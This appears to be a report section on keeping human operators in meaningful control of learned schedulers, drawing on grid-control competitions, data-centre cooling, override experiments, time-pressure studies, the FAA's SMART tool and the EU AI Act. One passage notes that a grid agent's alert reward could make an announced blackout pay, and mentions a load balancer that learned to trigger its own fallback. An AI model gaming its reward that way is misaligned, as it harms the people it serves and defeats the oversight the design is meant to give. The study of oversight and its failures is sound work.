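where r is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the model decides, loss measures how bad a decision turns out to be, and k is the cost of the person's time. The system should pass on a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus k.

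A person should take over when this would reduce the expected loss from errors by more than the value of the person's time, and the model's uncertainty alone doesn't determine that. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 units and the person's time as a loss of 5. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong and the person 38%, the expected loss is 40 if the model keeps the case and 43 if it passes the case on, so the model should keep it. If the model has a 15% chance of being wrong and the person 2%, the expected loss is 15 if the model keeps the case and 7 if it passes the case on, so the person should decide, even though the model is much more confident than in the first case.

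To learn this, the system needs evidence of how well people do on the same kinds of cases. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods assume one model and one person, and learn the handover rule from a fixed set of past cases and expert decisions. A dispatch service would therefore need records of its operators' decisions and their outcomes, which the log described in the previous section could supply.

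A fixed cost k ignores the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace it with a cost that depends on how many cases are already waiting. Their setting is a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system pays for each wrong answer, for each review, and for every period a question spends in the queue. The best policy passes on a question when

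cost of an error × chance that the model is wrong > cost of a review + future cost of a longer queue

The same uncertain case may go to an operator when the queue is short and stay with the model during a surge. Suppose an error costs 100 units and a review costs 5. If the queue is short and one more case adds only 10 units of future waiting cost, the system should send the operator any case where the model has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If a backlog raises the waiting cost to 40, the system should send only cases where that chance is above 45%. When the queue is full, the model has to decide every case.

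Saketos and colleagues also treat the model's accuracy as unknown at the start. The system gets feedback on an answer only after it passes the question to an expert and the expert deals with it. If the first few reviews happen to make the model look better than it is, a simple learning method can stop passing on similar questions and never correct the overestimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. It sends more cases to the experts at first, but still takes the queue into account.

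In tests on mathematical and medical questions, Saketos and colleagues found that accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next one arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when experts were slower. Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right, which is unlikely to hold for a tired dispatcher. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption and lets a person's accuracy vary with the work they have already done. It also sets upper and lower limits on the person's workload, and the lower limit might help operators stay in practice.

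The period over which a limit applies matters too. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take in each batch, because a workload that balances over a month may be impossible on a particular day. For a dispatcher, even a day is too long a period. A dispatcher who spends 40 seconds on each case can handle 480 in an eight-hour shift with time to spare, but can't keep up if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes.

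### A contest in asking for help

Learning to defer usually treats each case separately. Deciding when to defer is harder on a power grid, because trouble may build up over hours and a person needs warning before it becomes acute. In 2021, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, and several research groups held a competition to test whether learned controllers could give such warnings. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition, which attracted 100 participants.

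Each entry was a program, called an agent, that ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. The grid had 36 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent could switch lines, change the connections inside substations and adjust generators. An opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines and start a cascade of disconnections. The simulation ended early if any customer lost power.

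An agent that predicted its own failure could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the operator an attention budget. The budget held at most 3 points and regained 1.5 points a day, and each alarm used 1 point. With a full budget, an agent could raise three alarms in quick succession, but it then had to wait 16 hours to raise another.

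The organisers assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Its score was

100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25)

multiplied by 0.67 if it named the wrong area. A week without a blackout scored 100, so failing with a perfect warning was never better than not failing. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. (The scores in the results fit a version of the formula with the fraction squared, which treats small timing errors more leniently. A warning 20 minutes ahead then earns 64 points instead of 40.) Alarms made up 30% of the final score and the cost of running the grid 70%.

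The two best agents each ran the grid without a blackout in 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area, fewer than expected from random guessing among three areas.

The winner also raised fewer alarms, averaging 0.63 a day compared with 0.78 for the runner-up. It looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. About the runner-up, 10% of the time its budget was too low to raise an alarm. The winner's rate still works out at roughly 80 alarms over the whole test, for eight blackouts. Some of the extra alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

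In all three of the winner's unwarned blackouts, its best alarm came about ten minutes before the end, too late to count. Many such failures followed soon after the opponent cut an important line. Under the handover rule, a person should not take over in these cases. They need an automatic response, or a warning before the line fails.

Marot and colleagues then tried a simple rule as the alarm. It warned when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. They tested it with two agents, a passive one that never acted and a more capable one that chose its actions by simulation. Both agents failed in all 24 test months. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of those months for the passive agent but only 10 for the capable one. When the rule also simulated the failure of another line, these figures rose to 21 and 13.

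A capable agent solves the easy problems, so the alarm rule wastes alarms on overloads the agent can fix, and the remaining failures are harder to foresee. Alarm rules therefore need retesting whenever the learned policy improves.

No human operator took part in the competition, and alarms had no effect on the simulation. The 35-minute figure was a design choice, not a measurement of how long an operator needs to take over. The results show how well the agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented the blackout after a warning.

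### From alarms to assistants

The 2023 competition used a larger grid, with 118 substations and 186 lines, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winner, Artelys. Agents now also had to give an alert if they would be unable to cope with an unexpected line failure in the next hour. Because the alert comes before the line fails, a person might still have time to prepare.

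The software's default training rewards show how the designers weighed missed warnings against needless ones. They appear in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, where the outcome depends on whether the grid survives for an hour after the opponent cuts a line:

| | Alert beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

If p is the chance of a blackout after the line fails, the average reward is 3p − 1 for an alert and 1 − 11p for silence. The alert is better when p is above one in seven. At that threshold, up to six needless alerts for each useful one are acceptable, but whether an operator would tolerate that depends on how often alerts come.

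A blackout with an alert earns 2 points, while surviving without an alert earns only 1. An agent trained on this reward alone could therefore gain slightly from a blackout it had announced, as with the load balancer that learned to trigger its own fallback. The incentive is probably weak, because ending the week early forfeits later rewards and blackouts lose points elsewhere in the competition. The 2021 scoring avoided this incentive, and Marot and colleagues saw no sign of agents failing on purpose.

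Artelys won largely because of its alerts. It scored 61.5 for running the grid, slightly behind the runner-up's 61.9, and did worse on using renewable energy. But it scored 61.1 for alerts, compared with 49.0 and 46.6 for the next two. Artelys still thinks much work remains before operators can use such an agent, especially on the interface between operator and agent, and says its results need testing on real networks.

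The European project AI4REALNET takes up that work for power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to the project coordinator's presentation, *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026). Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. The project's official report on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, distinguishes full human control, joint control in which people and the AI learn from each other, and full AI control. By September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios, 62 performance metrics, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust.

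AINETUS, the project's assistant for grid operators, combines learned agents with a module that predicts when an agent will fail and an interface that warns operators of risks and suggests actions. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project is releasing it through LF Energy, a foundation for shared energy software, so no single organisation will own it. The failure predictor is based directly on the 2021 alarms. The most useful result the project could add would be a measurement of what real operators achieve after a warning, which the competition left out.

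### Leaving AI mode in a data centre

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a different arrangement for cooling Google's data centres, in which people could take authority away from the model without taking over its work. An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations, which operators checked and applied by hand. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. The later system issued a set of instructions every five minutes, so operators would have had 288 sets a day to check by hand.

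In the 2018 version, the controller collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the settings that should use the least energy within its safety limits. It ruled out low-confidence actions, then checked the chosen action against limits that the data centre's operators had written. The model ran in the cloud, so the on-site control system checked the instructions again, against its own limits, before carrying them out.

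If the controller broke a safety limit despite these checks, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, for any reason, and conventional on-site rules then took over the cooling. The system made both changes gradually, because a sudden jump in the settings could have disturbed the cooling.

This design divides the work sensibly. The operators used their knowledge to set the limits in advance, and they kept the authority to suspend the model. An operator who distrusted the model could suspend it within seconds, without first knowing the right settings.

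Energy efficiency improved by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, compared with before the AI took control. Google had deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators left AI mode, how often the automatic switch occurred, or how well the conventional rules did afterwards. Their article is good evidence that such a system can save energy in real data centres, but it provides little evidence of how much each safeguard contributed.

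Mistakes are also easier to recover from in cooling than in dispatch, because a data centre warms up over minutes and the conventional rules had already run the cooling before the AI was installed. A scheduler can use the same kind of fallback only if its heuristic can handle the full workload.

### Do overrides improve results?

Operators who can overrule a model will sometimes replace a good decision with a worse one. Field experiments can measure how often this happens by randomizing whether the operator's choice takes effect. Comparing overridden decisions with the rest doesn't measure this, because operators tend to step in when a case is unusual.

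In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool that recommended which products to remove from which stores. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profitability for new products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know about the cars it fits.

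A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that merchants' changes to a sales forecast raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The algorithm used the changed forecast to decide how much stock to hold.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The 10% of products with the highest margins accounted for about two thirds of the total gain from merchants' changes to the forecasts, and the top 20% accounted for nearly all of it. For some low-margin products, the changes reduced profits. Merchants changed about four in five forecasts in both the higher-margin and lower-margin halves of the range, so most of their effort brought little gain.

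Kesavan and colleagues also explain why a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Let e be the algorithm's error and a the person's adjustment. The variance of the error, a measure of how widely it scatters, changes by

variance of a + 2 × covariance of e and a

The first term is always positive, because any adjustment adds some noise. The second is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment helps only if this effect outweighs the noise. In the experiment the first term was 2,361 and the second −4,130, so the merchants reduced the variance by about 1,770. With half as much useful knowledge and the same noise, they would have increased the variance.

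The two experiments are consistent with the idea that people should correct a model's inputs rather than its decisions, but they can't prove it, because they involved different kinds of decision as well as different kinds of override. Still, the idea suits dispatch. A dispatcher who learns of a closed bridge could mark it on the map and let the scheduler recompute every affected journey, whereas choosing another ambulance by hand would correct only one decision.

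Other studies also found mixed results. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while large downward ones tended to help. In two experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers can overrule a pricing algorithm, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that some overrides helped and others did harm, and that it was possible to predict which.

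People sometimes override an algorithm because its instructions are hard to follow, not because they know better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied workers at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm prescribes a box for each order and how to pack it. Workers deviated from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall. Sometimes the worker had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly, so the worker took a bigger box.

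Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. The experiment didn't test a ban on overrides, so it doesn't measure how useful the remaining overrides were. It does suggest that override logs can help identify problems with a scheduler. If dispatchers keep rejecting the same kind of assignment, such as a long trip at the end of a shift, the scheduler may be proposing something that crews can't easily do.

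The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to urgent dispatch. Merchants can take their time over a product, and a poor choice costs some profit. A dispatcher may have only seconds, and time pressure can change the quality of a person's judgement. Dispatch decisions also affect one another. Overriding the choice of ambulance for one patient may leave another without a vehicle, so comparing single calls could leave out much of the harm or benefit. And profit doesn't measure whether someone had the authority to decide, though that authority may be the reason for involving a person.

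The pattern behind the percentages is more likely to carry over to dispatch. In both retail experiments, overrides helped most with new products, where the algorithm had little history to use, and helped little or not at all with established ones. A dispatch service shouldn't assume that its operators resemble either group of merchants, but it can test whether their overrides help. It could start with work that can safely wait, such as planned patient transfers. It would carry out the operator's choice for a random half of the overridden assignments and the scheduler's choice for the other half, and operators would need a way to exempt any case they considered unsafe. The service could then compare delays across whole shifts, for each reason operators gave, to see which kinds of override help enough to justify the 40 seconds of an operator's time.

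## How can operator control stay meaningful under time pressure?

An operator has meaningful control over a learned scheduler only if, when a decision is due, they have time to act, enough information to judge the decision, a command that takes effect, and the competence and authority to use it. If any of these is missing, the operator may still be formally in charge, and is then held responsible for decisions they had no real chance to change.

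### How a system fails each test

Time is the easiest test to fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve each ambulance assignment, and the system treats five seconds without a response as approval. The dispatcher in the previous section needs 20 seconds just to understand a case, so every assignment goes ahead before the dispatcher can judge it, and the system still logs it as approved by a person.

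Extra time doesn't help an operator who lacks information. If the screen shows only the proposed ambulance and a button to accept it, the dispatcher can't see which other vehicles are free or how old their reported locations are. In London in 1992, staff were ordered to use the vehicles the computer proposed, but the computer often had the wrong locations for them.

A command can fail even when the operator makes the right choice. A "suspend" button might stop the model from making new decisions but leave 40 earlier instructions in a queue, so crews keep receiving them for several minutes. The button may also depend on the same network as the scheduler, so a network failure would disable both.

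Operators can have competence and authority on paper but lack them in practice. An operator who has never assigned vehicles by hand can't take over the work after switching the model off. An operator who must justify every rejection in writing, but no acceptance, will soon learn to accept. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight.

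All four tests have to be met at once. If each is met in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all four are met in only 81%. In practice the failures tend to coincide, because a surge of work leaves less time for each case and delays the data. Control is therefore weakest during a surge, when the operator most needs it.

### When to show the model's advice

Operators often see the model's proposal before they have formed a view of their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that order matters when people are in a hurry. Participants recruited online chose medicines for fictional aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI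 alone scored 70%.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw the advice together with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some got a random mixture, and some got no advice. About half of the participants also saw a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero but didn't stop anyone from continuing. Over-reliance is the share of flawed recommendations that people accepted. Each cell below gives the result without timers, then with them:

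| Advice | Average score | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 51% | 86 s, 44 s | |
| With the puzzle | 77%, 74% | 76 s, 41 s | 41%, 59% |
| After a first answer | 79%, 76% | 79 s, 55 s | 36%, 44% |

Without timers, seeing the advice first rather than later made no clear difference. With timers, people who saw it first were 14 seconds faster but accepted many more flawed recommendations. The small difference in their scores could easily be due to chance.

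In the earlier workload example, with one case a minute, adding those 14 seconds to the 40 a dispatcher spends on each case would raise the average wait from 80 seconds to about eight minutes. Asking for a first answer on every case could therefore do more harm through delay than it prevents through better judgement.

It may be better to ask only some operators, and only on some cases, for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. Under time pressure, the half that over-relied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came later. The other half scored about the same either way but worked faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it justifies running a trial but not yet setting a rule for a control room. Over-reliance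 in the first half of a session predicted over-reliance in the second, so a system could probably learn which operators would benefit from answering first.

Showing the advice last is also risky, because a rushed operator may ignore it even when it is good. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and others, in which people who had less time to reconsider a first answer usually relied on the AI less.

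An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests that habits formed under pressure can persist. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who began without timers worked more slowly at first, but after one timed block they kept up the faster pace even without timers. Because participants did both timed and untimed work, the two conditions were harder to compare. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose from 51% to 56%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

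The puzzles put all the relevant information on the screen, and nothing serious depended on the answers. Real dispatchers know their district and their crews, which should help them spot bad advice, but they handle several cases at once. The experiments are good evidence that time pressure changes how people use advice, but they provide only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a control room.

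### AI support in a simulated control room

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real operating conditions. In the study, 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had written procedures on screen. About half also had a panel that named the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and suggested actions, including exact control settings. A probabilistic model identified the likely cause, and a reinforcement learning policy calculated the settings.

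People with AI support reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner, followed the prescribed actions more closely, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload than people without it. But the two groups recovered from the faults about equally often, and the group without AI scored higher on overall performance. When a second critical alarm triggered a flood of others, participants with AI found it hard to recover the plant and follow the suggestions precisely.

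Situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, also appears to have fallen with AI support. The paper's abstract says that it improved, but the results section says that questionnaires showed it was lower. A lower workload may therefore mean either that the support removed needless searching or that people stopped following the state of the plant.

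Within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions closely tended to recover faster and have better awareness. That doesn't show that following the AI improved their awareness, because people who understood the plant well may have found the suggestions easier to follow.

The comparison between the groups is also hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues present it in a chart without numerical values, which leaves the size of the differences unclear. They also define overall performance in two ways, first by recovery time and then by how correctly people stabilised the plant. By the first definition, the AI group should have done better. They describe a more favourable study of nuclear plant procedures, in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with a support system. The safest conclusion is that a support system can save time without improving the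 outcome, so a control room should measure both in a test that includes a flood of alarms.

### Takeover time and lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard to keep operators ready to take over from an automated system. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. That includes dealing with failures, which takes more skill than routine work. But people keep up that skill by doing routine work, so they get less practice as the automation improves.

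Bainbridge also observed that operators in process plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has been in the room for hours without following the work may need similar time to catch up, but a sudden handover doesn't allow it.

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in automated cars. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Planning for the average would leave the slowest drivers without enough time. These drivers could see the whole situation through the windscreen, whereas a dispatcher who takes over 30 open calls has to find out what each patient needs and which crews have already set off, so the drivers' times are probably far too low for dispatch. A service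 has to measure its own operators' takeover times, both during busy periods and after long quiet ones.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool to help them find growths during colonoscopies. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the months after, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced and the fall came within months, so a dispatch service shouldn't assume that years of experience will protect its operators from losing skill.

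Over-reliance and loss of skill can reinforce each other. An operator who accepts nearly every proposal gets little practice at judging them, which makes the next one harder to judge and gives the operator more reason to accept it. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods because their attention fades when little happens. So telling operators to pay closer attention is unlikely to work for long.

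### Four forms of operator control

Operators can approve each decision, veto decisions within a time window, set limits and priorities for the scheduler, or suspend it altogether. Each form has a different result when the operator says nothing, and each stops working at a different pace:

| Form of control | If the operator stays silent | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The work waits, or a heuristic acts at a time limit | Decisions arrive faster than the operator can judge them |
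| Veto | The decision stands | The window is too short, or too many windows are open at once |
| Limits and priorities | The last settings stay in force | Conditions change faster than people can revise the settings |
| Suspension | The learned scheduler carries on | Harm builds up faster than people notice it |

At 40 seconds a case, a dispatcher can approve at most 90 decisions an hour, and fewer if waits are to stay short. But approval usually stops being a real check before a queue forms. In the puzzle experiment, people with timers spent about half as long on each puzzle as people without them when the advice came first, and they accepted more flawed recommendations. A busy dispatcher may likewise keep the queue short by approving cases without reading them, so a short queue doesn't show that anyone is checking the decisions.

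A veto lets work continue without the operator's approval, so the operator can choose which decisions to review. Suppose a scheduler makes 10 decisions a minute, each can be reversed for two minutes, and the operator can check 1.5 a minute. Then 85% of the decisions stand unreviewed. The veto is therefore mostly nominal unless the system picks out the decisions where a person is likely to help.

Operators can set limits and priorities in advance, so they have time to think even when the scheduler makes individual decisions quickly. A dispatcher might tell the scheduler to keep two ambulances north of the river, and a grid operator might cap the flow on a damaged line. A single setting then governs thousands of decisions. For systems with many interacting models, Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible, and that designers may have to build in guardrails before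 deployment. But limits can become outdated. Two ambulances may be enough on a normal night and far too few during a flood, and a setting for a road closure may still be in force after the road reopens.

Suspension also works at any decision rate, but the scheduler keeps acting until the operator notices a problem. At 1,000 decisions a second, an operator who takes 20 seconds to react stops the scheduler after 20,000 more decisions. Automatic triggers must therefore handle any fault that can do serious harm in that time. Suspension suits slower problems, and situations the triggers don't measure.

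Operators of a processor scheduler can realistically only set limits and suspend it. An ambulance service can combine all four forms of control. Its managers could set the minimum cover for each district, and its dispatchers could veto ordinary assignments while the crew is still on its way. The service could require approval only for the rare decision to divert a crew from one patient to another, so that dispatchers get few enough requests to read each one carefully. If no answer came, a heuristic would decide. Any dispatcher could suspend the model.

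### What helps an operator in a hurry

Early warning gives an operator more time, provided the warning is specific. "No free ambulance in the east within 15 minutes" is more useful to a dispatcher than "Low confidence" because it includes where the problem is and how long there is to act. The system should also remove a warning once the problem has passed, so that operators don't have to sort old alarms from new ones.

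Abbas and colleagues propose using the operator's behaviour as a warning sign. A model would use the plant data, the alarms and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator can cope. If it predicts that they can't, it would offer to automate part of the recovery. This could help when the operator is too busy to ask for help. But a mistaken offer would interrupt them during the recovery, so they should be able to refuse it in one step.

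The system can also compute a safe option in advance, such as the closest suitable ambulance, and show it beside the model's proposal. The operator then doesn't have to think of an alternative under pressure, and the system can use the same option if the operator doesn't respond. As with advice shown first, a hurried operator may choose the safe option without considering anything else. That is acceptable if the option is safe, so the screen should show how long ago it was computed and remove it once it no longer applies, for example because the ambulance has taken another call.

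Suspending the scheduler should take one step, as it did in Google's data centres, where operators could leave AI mode at any time. The command should reach the part of the system that acts, not only the model, and should work over a separate connection. The system should then confirm what has happened, for example "model off, closest-ambulance rule on, 12 earlier instructions still active". Without the count of active instructions, operators may think they have stopped work that is still going on.

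A service needs enough dispatchers on duty to handle a model failure, because many cases then arrive together. Suppose 12 cases come back at once, each with three minutes left. Sending the instruction takes 10 seconds, which leaves each dispatcher 170 seconds to work. At 40 seconds a case, one dispatcher can finish four, so the service needs three dispatchers. If a precomputed option halves the time per case, one dispatcher can finish eight, and two are enough. A service with only one dispatcher on duty at night should let the heuristic take most of these cases and pass on only those where a person is likely to know more.

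Real failures are usually too rare to keep operators in practice. If the model fails twice a year and five teams share the shifts, each team meets a failure about once every two and a half years. Regular drills can provide the missing practice. A useful drill begins without warning, in the middle of other work, with some of the data missing. The service measures how long people take to understand the situation. Dispatchers can also practise on real cases by each assigning a share of the non-urgent journeys unaided. Nobody has established how much practice is enough for dispatchers, so a service has to watch whether drill results decline between sessions.

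The log described earlier should also cover decisions where the operator could have stepped in but didn't. For each one, it should add what the screen showed, how much time was left and how long the operator took. A log of overrides alone can't show whether the operator considered the other decisions or never saw them.

### What a low override rate means

If operators override only 1% of decisions, the model may be very good or the operators may be inattentive. Let e be the share of the model's decisions that are bad, d the share of bad decisions that operators override, and f the share of good decisions that they override by mistake. Then

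override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Two services with almost the same override rate can be in very different positions:

| | Good model, attentive operators | Poor model, inattentive operators |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions by the model | 1% | 10% |
| Bad decisions that operators override | 90% | 9% |
| Good decisions that operators override | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Override rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Bad decisions that take effect, per 10,000 | 10 | 910 |

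A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Overrides may fall because a new version of the model makes fewer mistakes, or because operators trust it and have stopped checking. Setting a target for the rate makes it even less informative, since operators can meet the target without looking at any cases.

The service can tell the two situations apart by reviewing a random sample of accepted decisions. An experienced dispatcher who doesn't know what the model proposed could judge 100 of them without time pressure. About nine of the 100 would be bad in the service with the poor model, and most likely none would be in the other service. The reviewer should see only the information that was available at the time, because hindsight makes sound decisions that turned out badly look like mistakes.

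Response times are an early sign that is easier to collect. If a case takes 20 seconds to understand and an operator accepts most proposals within three seconds, the operator is probably not checking them. Trainers can measure d directly in drills because they know which proposals are bad, although operators who know they are in a drill may be more careful than usual.

### SMART in US air traffic management

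In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI tool for air traffic managers called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). SMART combines 200 data streams to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights, according to the FAA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. After a trial in the Washington area, the FAA extended it on 10 November to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Pope (2026) notes in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* that lawmakers had sought a pause.

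SMART predicts where traffic or weather will cause trouble and recommends other routes, but it doesn't direct aircraft. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, explain that a team near Washington analyses the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre. The command centre passes them to air traffic controllers, who consider whether to use them. The head of Air Space Intelligence, the company that designed SMART, says the human operator makes the decision. In this report's terms, this is approval. If nobody acts on a recommendation, flights presumably keep their existing routes.

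Time is probably the easiest of the four tests for SMART to pass, because rerouting around a storm involves planning ahead, and doing nothing leaves controllers with the procedures they already use. But each stage in the chain takes some of the planning time, and storms move quickly. A gap between two storms may have closed by the time a recommendation reaches the controller.

Competence is more doubtful. In a letter of 13 October asking for an official audit, House Democrats wrote that front-line safety staff had apparently had little or no say in SMART's development and had received limited training. The letter came from political opponents of the administration and predates the national expansion, so it isn't firm evidence of how well prepared staff are now. The chain also creates a risk that has little to do with the model, because specialists, the command centre and controllers may each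 assume that someone else has checked a recommendation.

The FAA credits SMART with helping 180 flights avoid bad weather and other problems during the Washington trial. Ortutay and Funk report that each flight was on average 10 minutes shorter and used 80 gallons less fuel. These figures suggest that many of the recommendations were useful, but they are weak evidence about the quality of human control because they don't show how many recommendations people rejected, how long people had to decide, or whether they caught the bad ones.

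On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Officials and Air Space Intelligence said SMART was not involved, though the timing had raised suspicions, and later findings point to the communications network. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. According to the FAA, roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed ageing equipment. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the stop did not directly cause all of them.

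The parties still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says a recent change from copper to fibre made it worse. The router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. On 1 December the head of the FAA told a House panel that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" of a new router, which could not configure itself properly because of a fault in the main fibre line, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). None of these accounts implicates SMART in the failure.

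The ground stop still shows how much operator control depends on a working connection. FAA staff had the authority to stop departures, and the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says they used it out of caution. But nobody could restore normal traffic by choosing better routes, because the network linking the centres was unstable. A fallback that relies on people needs a way for them to send instructions when the main network is down.

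### What the EU's AI Act and a 2026 framework ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and safety components used in managing road traffic and electricity supply. A scheduler that assigns ordinary tasks to a processor would normally not be on that list.

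Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article says they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

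When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The two articles cover three of the four tests: information, an effective command, and competence with authority. They set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases for one person. They also don't specify how quickly a stop button must work or what should happen if the overseer doesn't respond. The Act requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which allows time limits but doesn't make them mandatory.

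The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which 20 researchers from several disciplines wrote after a seminar in 2025, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. People can monitor a system effectively only if the relevant information is available and they detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene effectively, they must be capable of acting, and the action must be feasible in the situation.

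The framework also separates oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. This separation helps when a scheduler makes 1,000 decisions a second, because engineers can study a week of decisions and change the limits even though nobody can correct each decision as it happens.

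Organisations can use the framework's template to record who oversees what, with which tools and powers. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other, much as the people in SMART's chain might.

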